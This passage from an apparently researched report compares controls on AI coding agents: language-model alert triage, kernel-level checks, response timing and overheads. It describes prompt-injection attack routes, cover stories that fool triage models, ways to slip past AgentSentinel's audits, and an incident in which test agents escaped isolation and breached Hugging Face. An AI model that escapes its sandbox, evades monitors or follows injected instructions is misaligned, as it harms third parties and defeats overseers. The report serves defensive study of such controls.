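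Evidence on how many alerts go unread is much weaker. SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a vendor-sponsored paper, reports that nearly half do and attributes the figure to the 2025 SANS survey. A survey by the security company Vectra AI, reported by Techzine, gives 63 percent. Prophet Security's *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report* gives 40 percent, with an average wait of 56 minutes before anyone looks at an alert. Vectra and Prophet both sell products meant to reduce the alert load. Prophet's average of 960 alerts a day is also much higher than the median of about 100 in its next survey, described by Kohgadai (2026) in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*. A few very large organisations can pull an average far above the median, so neither figure is a reliable guide to a particular team's load.

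### Language models as triage analysts

Many SOCs now use AI to cope with the volume of alerts. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) found that 79 percent of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36 percent have built them into a defined workflow. In Canale's tests, a language model took between 0.9 and 6 seconds to judge an alert. The number of real attacks it dismisses matters more than its speed, because analysts may never look at a closed alert again.

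Results depend heavily on whether the model has to find the evidence itself. The benchmark in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) supplies the relevant network data with each alert. GPT-5 classified 98 percent of alerts correctly on one dataset and 97.1 percent on another. The second dataset contained only five real attacks, of which GPT-5 found four.

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, instead gave a model one alert at a time and let it search a live SIEM. They tested five ways of organising the investigation on 225 attack alerts and 1,022 harmless ones. All five used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and in each the model dismissed at least 40.4 percent of the attack alerts.

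Empty searches were a common factor in missed attacks. With one approach, the model dismissed 98.6 percent of attack alerts when all its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3 percent when at least one returned a record. An empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong address or hour. Asking the model to review its own decision corrected 16 errors but introduced 79.

The researchers then designed AIDA, in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. Closing an alert requires positive evidence that the activity was harmless or a complete enough search. AIDA missed 3.1 percent of attack alerts and sent 18.4 percent of all alerts to analysts.

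That improvement may not carry over to other networks. The researchers designed AIDA after studying failures on the same alerts. In addition, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two rules about web-server errors, which produced no harmless alerts in the sample. Escalating every alert from those rules would have missed 2.2 percent of attack alerts and caused no false escalations.

Canale tested models on a wider range of attacks. The models removed 90 percent of the false alerts they examined but also dismissed 31 to 44 percent of the attacks. They dismissed more attacks when the attacker wrote a cover story into a field the models would read. An agent's trace has many places for such a story, including file names, commands and the text of web pages, and AgentSight's second model reads this kind of text.

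Canale's remedy is to limit the model's authority with fixed rules. Alerts with a risk score of at least 0.9 go straight to analysts, and the model may dismiss others only if its confidence is at least 0.9. Under these rules, the complete system found 61 percent of attacks with 5.8 false alerts a day across three simulated networks, and the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to its judgement. On three new networks, the system found 57 percent of attacks and the model dismissed four attacks. Among attack types that Canale had left out of the tuning, the system found only 17 percent of attacks.

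## Whether a response after the event comes in time

However well a team sorts its alerts, a response can only prevent harm that hasn't happened yet. Let *c*, *d*, *g* and *r* be the times that collection, detection, triage and response take. The response prevents the harm only if:

*c* + *d* + *g* + *r* < *n*

Here *n* is the time from the first recorded sign of trouble to the point of no return.

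Some harm builds up gradually. If it builds up evenly over a period D and the whole response takes a shorter time R, the response prevents a fraction 1 − R/D of the harm. The table below applies this to an automatic response that takes two minutes and a human one that takes three and a half hours, which is roughly how long staff at the supercomputing centre in Illinois took to block the server that an attacker had broken into.

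| Harm | Response after 2 minutes | Response after 3.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file | Too late | Too late |
| Copying a database over one hour | Prevents 97% | Too late |
| An intrusion that lasts a week | Prevents nearly all | Prevents 98% |

Deleting a file takes one system call, which usually finishes in well under a millisecond, so an alert can come in time to prevent the deletion only if the attacker did something suspicious earlier. If there is a recent backup, the deletion does lasting damage only if something needs the file before anyone restores it.

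The percentages in the other two rows are optimistic. An attacker who copies a database can start with the most valuable records. A week-long intrusion contains many thefts and changes, each of which becomes irreversible at its own time, and the worst may come in the first hour.

In the test-script example, the helper file sends the credentials a fraction of a second after reading them, so no analyst could stop the upload. But the attacker still has to use the credentials. If the company cancels them first, it may still protect the cloud account, even hours after the theft.

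### A test of refusing first and killing afterwards

Joos and Pradel's evaluation of AgentBouncer puts a control that decides before each operation alongside one that kills the process afterwards. They started from RedCode-Exec, a collection of risky code, and built 85 attack goals, with five variations on each of 17 kinds of attack. Each goal reached the agent by four routes, which makes 340 attacks:

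- a command in the task description, disguised as a necessary setup step
- a tool that does what it advertises and also carries out the attack
- a malicious script already on the machine, with an instruction in the task to run it
- a repository that launches the attack when the agent runs its tests or imports its code

The test-script example uses the last route. Joos and Pradel paired every attack with a programming task from SWE-bench Verified, a set of GitHub issues with tests that check each solution. The agent was mini-SWE-agent, running on GPT-5.6 Luna. An attack counted as successful if it had its intended effect, such as changing a file or sending a request to the researchers' server.

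| Control | When it decides | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 99.41% | 71.47% |
| LlamaGuard-Prompt | Before the agent starts | 84.12% | 75.29% |
| Drift | Before each tool call | 83.53% | 67.06% |
| AgentSpec | Before each tool call | 28.82% | 63.53% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | Before each tool call | 11.47% | 1.18% |
| AgentSentinel | After a system event | 33.82% | 76.47% |
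| AgentBouncer | Before a system call | 10.59% | 72.94% |

AgentBouncer's advantage over the unsupervised agent in completed tasks amounts to about one task in 85, which is well within chance.

The two LlamaGuard controls use a classifier from Meta to check either the initial prompt or each tool call. Drift compares tool calls with a plan that a language model generates from the task. AgentSpec applies handwritten rules, and it stopped many attacks largely because one rule blocked every use of Python. All four decide before anything runs, but an early decision is of little use if the control cannot observe the harmful operation. LlamaGuard-Prompt and Drift stopped far fewer attacks than AgentSentinel did with its late kills, and they stopped none of the attacks hidden in a malicious tool, because nothing in the prompt or the tool call revealed them.

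#### How much the late kill matters

In the clearest case, the malicious patch tool, AgentSentinel killed the process only after the group-password file, `/etc/gshadow`, was gone. Joos and Pradel point out that an attacker could split a larger attack into steps that each need only one system call, so that every step takes effect before the process is killed.

AgentSentinel's kill came too late to prevent the full effect in 24 attacks. In 37 more, it interrupted the attack after part of the effect had occurred. For example, an upload could reach the attacker's server with some of its content missing.

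These cases account for only some of the 115 attacks that AgentSentinel let succeed. The paper's wording suggests that the 37 partial cases count as blocked. If so, an AgentSentinel that killed processes instantly but was no more accurate at identifying attacks would still have let through 91 attacks (27 percent), compared with 36 for AgentBouncer. Even if all 37 count as successful attacks, late responses account for only about half of AgentSentinel's failures.

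Many of the other failures came from gaps in AgentSentinel's monitoring. It had no access to the web address or content of a request, and it classified the connection to the attacker as safe in 32 of 100 network attacks. AgentBouncer, whose proxy decrypts web traffic, did so in two. AgentSentinel also received no event when an attack killed an unrelated background process, and 16 of 20 such attacks succeeded. The 23-point gap between the two systems therefore doesn't measure the benefit of acting earlier.

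#### The attacks that AgentBouncer allowed

No attack succeeded in 11 of the 17 categories. Most of the 36 successful attacks were not clearly harmful on their own, such as reading a file that might be sensitive without doing anything with it. Five of the 20 attempts to put malicious code in `~/.bashrc` also succeeded, because AgentBouncer shows its judge which file a program is trying to write but not the content. Joos and Pradel add that the judge may approve a step that takes effect only after the agent has finished, such as writing code that a later automated build will run.

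Allowing a suspicious step is sometimes acceptable. In one attack, a program read a configuration file and then tried to send it to an outside server. AgentBouncer allowed the read on three of the four routes but blocked the upload every time. Reading the file does no damage by itself, so the control could wait until the program attempted something irreversible.

#### How far to trust the comparison

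AgentBouncer's developers ran the comparison, built the set of attacks and adapted some of the competing systems to work with their agent. For example, they rewrote AgentSpec's rules from Python to shell commands and changed Drift to accept arbitrary commands. Any of these choices could have put a competitor at a disadvantage. To avoid favouring their own system, they wrote no refusals for the known targets into AgentBouncer's preset profile, and they ran all the defences that use a general-purpose language model on the same one. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as both agent and judge, the attack success rate with AgentBouncer fell to 7.65 percent, so the result doesn't depend on one model.

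The model has probably encountered the SWE-bench tasks in training. Joos and Pradel argue that this would raise the task scores of all the controls equally. Prior exposure to the tasks shouldn't affect the timing of a kill.

### Whether AgentSentinel waits for a verdict

*AgentSentinel* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes its system as deciding before a sensitive operation takes place. When a tool attempts such an operation, the system suspends it while a set of rules or a language model examines it in light of the task, then resumes or terminates the process. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (2026) gives the same description. This is hard to reconcile with a test in which the password file disappeared before the process was terminated.

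A likely explanation is that AgentSentinel stops the process rather than the operation. On Linux, a stop signal normally takes effect after the current system call has finished, when the process is about to leave the kernel. If AgentSentinel relies on such a signal, the deletion is already complete when the process stops and the language model examines the operation. AgentSentinel uses LSM hooks, which can refuse an operation, but an eBPF program on a hook cannot wait several seconds for a language model to answer.

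Hu and colleagues don't describe the stopping mechanism in enough detail to show whether it acts in time. Their formal model includes a term for the partial effects that remain when the system terminates a harmful action. Joos and Pradel may also have configured AgentSentinel differently than its developers did, since users can choose which events it enforces. Still, Joos and Pradel's test recorded what happened to the files, which is better evidence about timing than a description of the design.

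Hu and colleagues tested AgentSentinel on 60 attack scenarios with four language models. Without a defence, an average of 87 percent of attacks succeeded. AgentSentinel's average defence success rate was 79.6 percent, ranging from 61.7 percent with GPT-4-Turbo to 96.7 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The paper defines success mainly by whether the system refused the harmful operations, so a defence could count as successful even if the system reached the correct verdict after the file was already gone. The 79.6 percent average therefore doesn't contradict the late kills that Joos and Pradel found.

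### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives dates for the agents' actions and the company's alerts.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What the companies knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Took control of an internal OpenAI server | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff advised that the test need not stop |
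| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server, which became unavailable | A second alert led OpenAI to discover the compromise and take the server offline |
| 7–8 July | Regained internet access on 8 July | OpenAI had resumed its hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems | |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | Gained further control inside OpenAI | A monitoring tool raised an alert about this internal activity |
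| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents with the breach |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role |

OpenAI identified its agents as the likely cause nine days after they first compromised Hugging Face's production systems and a week after their activity there ended. It did so only after investigating an alert about something else. OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face had therefore detected the attack and begun to respond before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. According to The Record, Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible when it disclosed the attack. A disclosure date shows only that the company had detected the incident by then.

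The starting date also depends on which actions one counts. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from 9 to 13 July, starting two days before OpenAI's date for the production compromise. OpenAI's report mentions steps before the compromise, including a search for exposed credentials on 10 July, which may explain some of the difference.

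A nine-day delay was far too long for this attack, because the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. A team as fast as the one in Illinois would have had time to intervene, but OpenAI would have needed an alert that led someone to the breach.

OpenAI's 27 June alert came two weeks before the compromise of Hugging Face, which left ample time to stop the tests. Staff correctly traced the activity to a hacking test but didn't treat it as a reason to end the test. The delay at this point came from triage, not the monitoring software. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

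The second alert led to a faster response. On 5 July, OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and over that day and the next it blocked the weaknesses it had found. The agents regained internet access three days later through a weakness that OpenAI didn't know about. A response can therefore come in time and still fail because it leaves another route open.

Stopping the agents also took time after OpenAI understood what had happened. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 22 administrator accounts and 311 repositories that carried messages. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the model family responsible, but it found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

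Outside checks cover only part of this timeline. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the two early alerts or the investigation that began on 19 July. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings.

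#### Would a check beforehand have stopped it?

The delays show that OpenAI's alerts and the responses to them didn't prevent the breach, but not that inline control would have. OpenAI's test environment already had some inline controls, and on 9 July one of them blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet. The block came in time, but it covered only one of the ways out, and the agent then found another.

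OpenAI had not applied all the controls that its customers get. One of these is auto-review, a mode of its coding agent Codex. Before a tool call that needs elevated permissions runs, another model examines it and, if it is risky, blocks it or asks the user. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it tested.

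That result suggests a check beforehand could have helped, but OpenAI tested the reviewer on recordings of attacks that the company had already identified. In a live test, the agents could have responded to refusals by trying other methods, as they did on 9 July. Unusually persistent agents might also have succeeded with the dangerous actions that the reviewer missed. Joos and Pradel's experiment gives better evidence that a refusal can stop an attack in progress, although its attacks were much simpler than the Hugging Face breach.

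Public incident reports can show where a response failed, but they can't show how often alerts come too late, because a company that stops an agent within minutes may have nothing to disclose. Reports of serious breaches therefore mostly describe slow or ineffective responses. Actions that the kernel blocked are even less likely to become news.

### Pausing an agent automatically

A control can also pause the agent when it detects something suspicious and leave the final decision for later. If *p* is the time the pause takes to come into effect, the timing condition becomes:

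*c* + *d* + *p* < *n*

Triage no longer counts towards the delay, because the analyst can investigate while the agent waits. A mistaken pause wastes some time but, unlike a mistaken kill, doesn't necessarily make the command fail.

How much a pause prevents depends on what it stops. If a control pauses the agent's session, the harness requests no further steps from the model, but a command that is already running may continue. In the test-script example, the whole theft happens during one command, so a pause before the model's next step would come too late. To prevent the theft, the control would have to suspend the Python process in the short interval between when it reads the credentials and when it sends them.

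Pausing a session is better suited to harm that takes many steps. An agent that copies a database through hundreds of separate queries gives a monitor time to notice the pattern and stop the rest. The Hugging Face attack was slower still, with 17,600 recorded actions over five days, an average of one every 25 seconds, although many agents were working at once. Pausing one session would have left the others running, so a monitor would have had to recognise that the sessions were part of the same attack.

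In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf recommends letting agents make approved read-only queries automatically, checking reversible changes more closely and requiring a person to approve irreversible ones. Because approval comes before the irreversible change, the time it takes can't make the response late. Assaraf runs Coralogix, which sells monitoring software, and offers no measurements of how well the arrangement works. Read-only queries can also do harm, because they can send confidential data into the context of a model on another company's servers.

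In AgentSentinel, pausing a process for a long audit can also make a legitimate command fail, because the harness limits how long each tool can run. Hu and colleagues therefore limited the audits of each process to a total of 110 seconds, about 90 percent of a tool's time limit. Once a process reaches that total, AgentSentinel stops suspending it and only records what it does.

The same control can therefore intervene early in a task but only log actions by the end. An attacker could exploit this switch by performing many sensitive but harmless operations before the real attack. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a tool with many sensitive operations could get past the audit this way, and propose reviewing the logs periodically to find what the system missed.

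AgentSentinel also enforces its rules only on processes near the top of the agent's process tree. In the tests, it suspended processes down to the fourth level, counting the agent as the first. One malicious operation came from a process at the fifth level, so AgentSentinel recorded it but never sent it for audit. In the test-script example, the shell, the script and Python could occupy the second, third and fourth levels. If the helper file started a separate program to upload the credentials, that program would be at the fifth level, and AgentSentinel would let it run.

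## What inline checks cost in time

An inline check makes a program wait whether or not anything is wrong. In the test-script example, the kernel would check every file that Python opens, and nearly all of them are harmless.

Published measurements of this delay look contradictory. Zheng and colleagues found that ActPlane slowed an agent's recorded work by 1.9 percent, while *ContractWarden* reports that ActPlane slowed a file-reading program by as much as 179 percent. Both figures can be right, because the same small delay matters more to some programs than to others:

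overhead = (*a* × N) / T

An inline control increases a program's running time by the fraction *a*N/T, where *a* is the time the control adds to each operation, N is the number of operations, and T is the running time without the control. If a control adds one microsecond to each operation, a program that performs 100,000 operations a second becomes 10 percent slower, while one that performs 100 a second becomes 0.01 percent slower. A published slowdown percentage is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the program.

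### A third slower, or a quarter of a microsecond

One of ContractWarden's test programs did nothing but open, read and close a file a million times. It took 765 milliseconds without ContractWarden and 1,020 milliseconds with it, which is 33 percent longer. The extra 255 milliseconds come to about a quarter of a microsecond per cycle. A program that also did something with the file's contents would take longer to run, so the same delay would be a smaller percentage of its running time.

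The researchers also switched the system on in stages. Loading its eBPF programs raised the time from 765 to 872 milliseconds, even before the test program was registered as an agent's task. Registering it, with every file allowed, raised the time to 1,020 milliseconds. Activating the file rules then made no measurable difference.

Most of the added time comes before any rule applies because the kernel runs the eBPF code at every hooked operation. The code first checks whether the process belongs to a task. For a registered process, it also keeps the labels on processes and files up to date. Checking a rule adds little time. The last stage, in which the test file had a protective rule, added about 0.01 microseconds per cycle. The researchers warn against concluding that rule lookups take no time, and the stage with every file allowed may already include much of the lookup work.

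The first stage also slows programs unrelated to the agent. On this test, an unregistered program ran 14 percent slower. Few ordinary programs open files this fast, but installing such a control on a shared machine still slows everyone's work slightly.

The percentage slowdown from the same system can also vary widely between machines. In a second set of tests, ContractWarden slowed file access by 12 to 13 percent in a virtual machine and by 36 to 62 percent on a fast physical one. The researchers explain that a fixed amount of checking takes up a larger share of a shorter run. Without checks, the test on an unrestricted file took 14.9 seconds in the virtual machine and 0.8 seconds on the physical one.

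ContractWarden's checks added about 1.8 seconds in the virtual machine and 0.5 seconds on the physical one. On the physical machine, the file operations sped up much more than the checks did, so the percentage overhead was higher. The researchers compare absolute times only within one machine, partly because the virtual machine adds its own scheduling delays.

ActPlane's overhead on these tests was 33 to 61 percent in the virtual machine and 137 to 179 percent on the physical machine. ContractWarden was faster at this task but supports far fewer kinds of rules.

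### From single operations to an agent's work

Zheng and colleagues measured how long individual operations take under ActPlane. The table gives the median times in microseconds.

| Operation | Without ActPlane | 1 rule | 32 rules | 100 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a process (`fork`) | 48.9 | 52.1 | 74.1 | 69.3 |
| Start a program (`exec`) | 248.3 | 264.0 | 314.9 | 317.0 |
| Open a file | 0.58 | 1.24 | 6.92 | 13.40 |
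| Write to a file | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Connect to an address | 0.58 | 0.61 | 1.98 | 3.17 |

Opening a file takes longer as the number of rules grows, because ActPlane looks up the path and goes through the rules. With 100 rules, it takes 23 times as long as without ActPlane, but the added delay is only 12.8 microseconds. AgentBouncer makes about 28,000 decisions per task. If each were for a file opening under 100 ActPlane rules, the checks would add about 0.4 seconds to a task that takes a minute.

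Zheng and colleagues tested complete workloads by replaying 68 tool actions from an agent's work, including 20 shell processes, and separately compiling the Linux kernel. With 32 rules, the replay took 1.9 percent longer and the compilation 6.5 percent longer. With 100 rules, the overhead was at most 8.4 percent. They attribute the difference to the time an agent spends waiting for the language model, 2 to 10 seconds per turn, whereas a compiler opens files and starts processes almost without a break.

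The 1.9 percent slowdown may be too high for a live agent. According to the researchers, all the checks in one tool call take between a millionth and a hundred-thousandth as long as one model turn, so at most about 100 microseconds. If the replay had paused for two seconds before each of the 68 actions, a 1.9 percent slowdown would add about 38 milliseconds per action, which is hundreds of times more. Perhaps the replay used shorter pauses, or the figure mostly reflects chance, since the researchers ran each configuration only three times.

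Their estimate for a tool call is also optimistic. Starting a single program under 100 rules adds 69 microseconds, and a test run can start several programs and open thousands of files. Even so, the total delay would usually be a small fraction of a second.

### Checks that leave the kernel

The delay grows by several orders of magnitude when another program makes the decision instead of the kernel, and again when a language model makes it.

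| Who or what decides | Example | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel rule | ContractWarden | About 0.25 microseconds to open, read and close a file |
| Kernel rule | ActPlane with 100 rules | 12.8 microseconds to open a file |
| Monitor at the edge of a virtual machine | Kairos | About 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per web request |
| Language model, for operations that no rule or stored answer covers | AgentBouncer | 3.3 seconds per judgement, 47 seconds per task |
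| Person | Approval of individual actions | Not measured in these studies |

#### The edge of a virtual machine

Hempel and colleagues measured Kairos by creating small files, writing to them, forcing them onto the disk, reading them and then deleting them. The five operations together took 9.62 milliseconds longer with Kairos than without it, an average of 1.9 milliseconds each. The added time probably differs a good deal between operations, because forcing data onto a disk is much slower than reading a file already in memory.

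The researchers call this delay negligible next to the time the model takes, which is fair for an agent that edits a few files between turns. But if a package installer writes 10,000 files into the project directory, at 1.9 milliseconds each, the agent waits an extra 19 seconds. Temporary files and the agent's own tools stay inside the virtual machine and avoid the delay, so the total delay depends on where a program does its work.

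These figures also leave out Kairos's judge. When there was no attack in the AgentDojo tests, the policy released 83 percent of actions without calling the judge. Calls to the judge increased the number of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, by 17.7 percent without an attack and by 33.6 percent under attack. Hempel and colleagues don't convert these increases into seconds.

#### A language model as judge

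Joos and Pradel found that AgentBouncer added 47 seconds to tasks that otherwise took 60, an increase of 79 percent. It also raised model costs by 38 percent, which was only about a third of a cent per task.

Only 0.03 percent of AgentBouncer's decisions reach the model, but they dominate the average. If *p* is the share of operations that go to the model, *m* the model's time and *f* the time for all other decisions, the average added time per operation is:

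*a* = *p* × *m* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

With *p* at 0.03 percent and *m* at 3.3 seconds, the first term alone is about 0.9 milliseconds, more than 3,000 times the delay ContractWarden adds to opening, reading and closing a file. Without stored answers and preset rules, *p* would be nearly 100 percent. Joos and Pradel calculate that the model would then take 25.5 hours and cost about 13 dollars for a single task.

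The model's judgements account for about 25 of the 47 added seconds. The paper doesn't explain the other 22. One likely source is the handover to AgentBouncer's own process, which looks up an answer while the program waits. If the handover accounted for all 22 seconds, each decision would take about 0.8 milliseconds. AgentBouncer's web proxy may also contribute. LlamaGuard-Prompt, which makes a single check before the agent starts, appeared to speed up the tasks by 6 percent. A check cannot make an agent faster, so differences of a few seconds between these averages may be due to chance.

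A faster model or more preset rules would shorten the delay. Joos and Pradel warn that adding rules to suit their own set of attacks would make the results look better without making the system more useful elsewhere.

Judging an operation after it runs doesn't necessarily save time. AgentSentinel, which killed processes too late in some of the same tests, increased running time by 356 percent, or about three and a half minutes per task. It called a language model 64 times per task, eight times as often as AgentBouncer did. AgentSpec's handwritten rules added no measurable time.

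#### A person

None of these experiments measured how long people take to approve an action. *ContractWarden* excludes human confirmation from its timings, and Hempel and colleagues tested only language models as judges.

If a developer took 20 seconds to answer each of AgentBouncer's eight or so difficult questions, the answers would take more than two and a half minutes, longer than the task itself. If the developer were in a meeting, the agent could wait an hour or reach a time limit, such as the four minutes Joos and Pradel allowed for each tool call.

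ContractWarden's contract takes the developer's time only once, before the task starts, no matter how often the agent later opens the listed files. But the developer has to choose those files before knowing what the agent will do.

### What recording costs by itself

A control that only records events also has to run code for each one. Under Agent-Warden, a program waits for the kernel to update the marks and write the record, but not for the graph to be built.

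*Agent-Warden* reports overheads of 0.2 and 1.1 percent on a desktop processor for its two ways of storing marks, and 3.5 percent for both on a slower ARM processor. The test ran a cycle 1,000 times, each time starting a process, running a command, and reading, writing and renaming files. On the desktop processor, results varied between rounds by more than the overhead. With 90 rounds, the 1.1 percent average is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the 0.2 percent average could be.

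Comparing these low percentages with ContractWarden's reveals little, because each Agent-Warden test cycle started a process and so took about 1.6 milliseconds instead of less than a microsecond. An overhead of 1.1 percent is then about 17 microseconds per cycle, nearly 70 times the delay that ContractWarden reported as 33 percent. The delays aren't a fair comparison either, because Agent-Warden's cycle contains more operations.

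The slower processor also had the higher percentage overhead here, the opposite of ContractWarden's result. A faster machine raises relative overhead only if it speeds up the ordinary work more than it speeds up the checks.

In the AgentSight evaluation, Zheng and colleagues timed a live coding agent with and without recording:

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
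| Studying a code repository | 128.0 s | 132.3 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.5 s | 23.6 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.4 s | 92.7 s | 0.4% |

The average slowdown is 2.9 percent, but each task ran only three times in each setting. A model's response time can easily vary by a second or more, as much as the whole difference in the code-writing task. If recording system events were the main cause of the slowdown, the compilation should have slowed down most, because it probably produced the most events per second, but it slowed down least. AgentSight's interception of the model's traffic may explain some of the difference, and chance may explain the rest. The agent doesn't wait for AgentSight's second language model.

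Recording and refusing inside the kernel therefore take similar amounts of time. Both require code at the hook and, if they track data, labels that the code keeps current. ContractWarden's staged test suggests that the final step, comparing an operation with a rule, adds little time. Recording has a much clearer speed advantage over inline checks that wait for a language model or a person.

### Which work slows down

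A check on system calls slows the tools but not the model's thinking. If tools take a share *s* of the total time, the overall slowdown is *s* times the slowdown of the tools. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) measured this share for several kinds of agent. On average, coding agents spent 39 percent of their time running local commands. The table below combines the paper's figures with the 6.5 percent slowdown that ActPlane caused in the kernel compilation. The last row uses the highest share for a single task in *AgentCgroup*, excluding agent startup time.

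| Work | Share of time spent in local tools | Overall slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 10.5% | 0.7% |
| Coding | 39% | 2.5% |
| Retrieval from local data | 62% | 4.0% |
| Most tool-heavy task | 86% | 5.6% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because each kind of work uses a different mix of system calls. A long calculation may run for minutes and make almost no system calls. A developer is most likely to notice the delay when compiling a large project, installing thousands of small files or running a test suite that starts many processes. A 6.5 percent slowdown adds 39 seconds to a ten-minute compilation.

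The model also affects the result. *AgentCgroup* found that tools took an average of 20 percent of active time with one model and 35 percent with another. If future models answered twice as fast and the tools stayed the same, the tools' share for coding agents would rise from 39 to about 56 percent, and the slowdown in the table would rise from 2.5 to 3.6 percent.

Pauses for the model hide less of the time spent on checks when a server runs many agents. While one agent waits, the processor works for the others, so time spent on checks reduces the number of agents it can serve. *Agent-Warden* gives some evidence on this, reporting that the kernel used 0.6 to 3.7 percent more processor time. *ContractWarden* does not yet measure several tasks running at once, network traffic, process creation or realistic agents.

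### The cost of a refusal

Most of the kernel measurements were taken when the control did not have to intervene. In all of ActPlane's speed tests, the rules were loaded but no operation broke one. In a separate test, ActPlane reported a violation within a median of 0.18 milliseconds, including the time to start the offending program. The agent then has to read the explanation and choose another step, which takes at least one more turn of the model.

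At the low end, that turn takes two seconds, the time ActPlane would need to check about 156,000 file openings against 100 rules. A developer may therefore save more time by correcting one rule that repeatedly blocks legitimate work than by cutting a few microseconds from every check.

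## How often legitimate work is blocked and harm is missed

A control's false-block rate is the share of legitimate actions it refuses, such as a deployment tool reading the cloud credentials it needs. Its miss rate is the share of policy violations it lets take effect, such as the helper file's upload.

An agent may attempt something it has no authority to do even during a harmless task, so a refusal there isn't always a false block. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on tool-using assistants, counted refusals by two defences in 1,242 attack-free runs each. One defence intervened in 32 runs, and every call it refused was unauthorised. The other intervened in 307 runs and mostly refused authorised calls. It later allowed 175 of these authorised calls, after a required step such as a confirmation, but never allowed another 147.

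Those 147 calls occurred in 101 runs, and 100 of those runs failed. Some would have failed anyway, since total failures rose by only 83, from 91 without a defence to 174 with it. A false alert would not have stopped any of these runs, because the agent carries on and an analyst spends time on the alert later. After a false block, the agent has to retry, find another way or give up.

A false block disrupts less work when the control refuses one system call instead of a whole command. In AgentBouncer's evaluation, Joos and Pradel found that only about 7 percent of tool calls with a false block failed because of it. For example, the command `ls` looks up the names of file owners in `/etc/passwd`. If AgentBouncer refuses that lookup, `ls` still lists the files, but with numbers instead of owner names. AgentSpec refused whole commands, and its ban on Python led the agent to submit mostly untested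 code.

Controls that block less legitimate work often miss more harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides, in place of the user, whether to allow actions by the company's coding agent. A fast first stage blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of dangerous ones. Adding a second stage, which rechecks the actions the first flagged, cut false blocks to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent. The miss rates come from only 52 dangerous actions, so the full system's true rate could plausibly be as low as 10 percent or as high as 30 percent.

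### ActPlane's compliance benchmark

Zheng and colleagues measured both kinds of error for ActPlane and four alternatives. They tested 38 of the 607 policies that kernel hooks could enforce, and 18 of the 38 concerned the order of events or the flow of data. For each policy, a language model wrote five traces, or recordings of plausible coding work, of which two complied with the policy and three violated it. This produced 76 compliant and 114 violating traces.

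The compliant traces are deliberately difficult. In some, the agent takes a permitted action close to the limit, and in others it takes an action that only resembles a violation. The violations take three forms. Under a ban on pushing code to the main branch, an agent might run `git push origin main` directly, put the command in a script and run that, or hide it in a file that appears to do something harmless.

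The researchers replayed each trace under each control and let the agent continue for up to five more steps. A language model then judged the outcome, using information about whether the trace was a violation, what the control had done and how the agent had responded. The researchers reviewed the judgements the model had marked for checking and 50 others chosen at random, and agreed with all of them.

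| Control | Handled correctly | Wrongly interfered (of 76) | Missed violations (of 114) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model checks each tool call | 48.4% | 28 | 70 |
| Fixed patterns check each tool call | 45.3% | 28 | 76 |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 48.9% | 24 | 73 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 1 | 87 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 18 | 28 |

ActPlane's advantage came mainly from catching violations in scripts and hidden files. The three controls on tool calls caught almost none of the hidden violations, because the forbidden command never appeared in a tool call. All the controls performed about equally well on direct violations.

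The percentages depend heavily on the mix of compliant and violating traces. A control that did nothing would handle all 76 compliant traces correctly and score 40 percent. One that treated every trace as a violation would score 60 percent, more than any of ActPlane's competitors. In ordinary work, violations should be much rarer. If only one trace in 100 were a violation and the error rates stayed the same, ActPlane would score 76 percent. The version without explanations would score 98 percent, even though it misses most violations.

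ActPlane interfered in 24 percent of compliant traces. The researchers designed those traces to provoke mistakes, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often ActPlane would interfere in everyday coding. The benchmark is better evidence that kernel checks find violations that tool-call checks miss.

#### Rules that are too broad

A rule that covered more than its policy caused the interference in 17 of the 18 compliant traces where ActPlane interfered. A language model had translated each policy into a rule before the test, and the kernel applied that rule exactly as written.

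This mistake is easy to make because the rule language lets a clause test only one of a command's arguments. A rule meant to ban pushes to the main branch could match `git` with the argument `push`, but that would also block pushes to any other branch. Matching `main` instead would block `git checkout main`, which only switches to that branch. These rules are illustrations, as the paper doesn't list the faulty ones.

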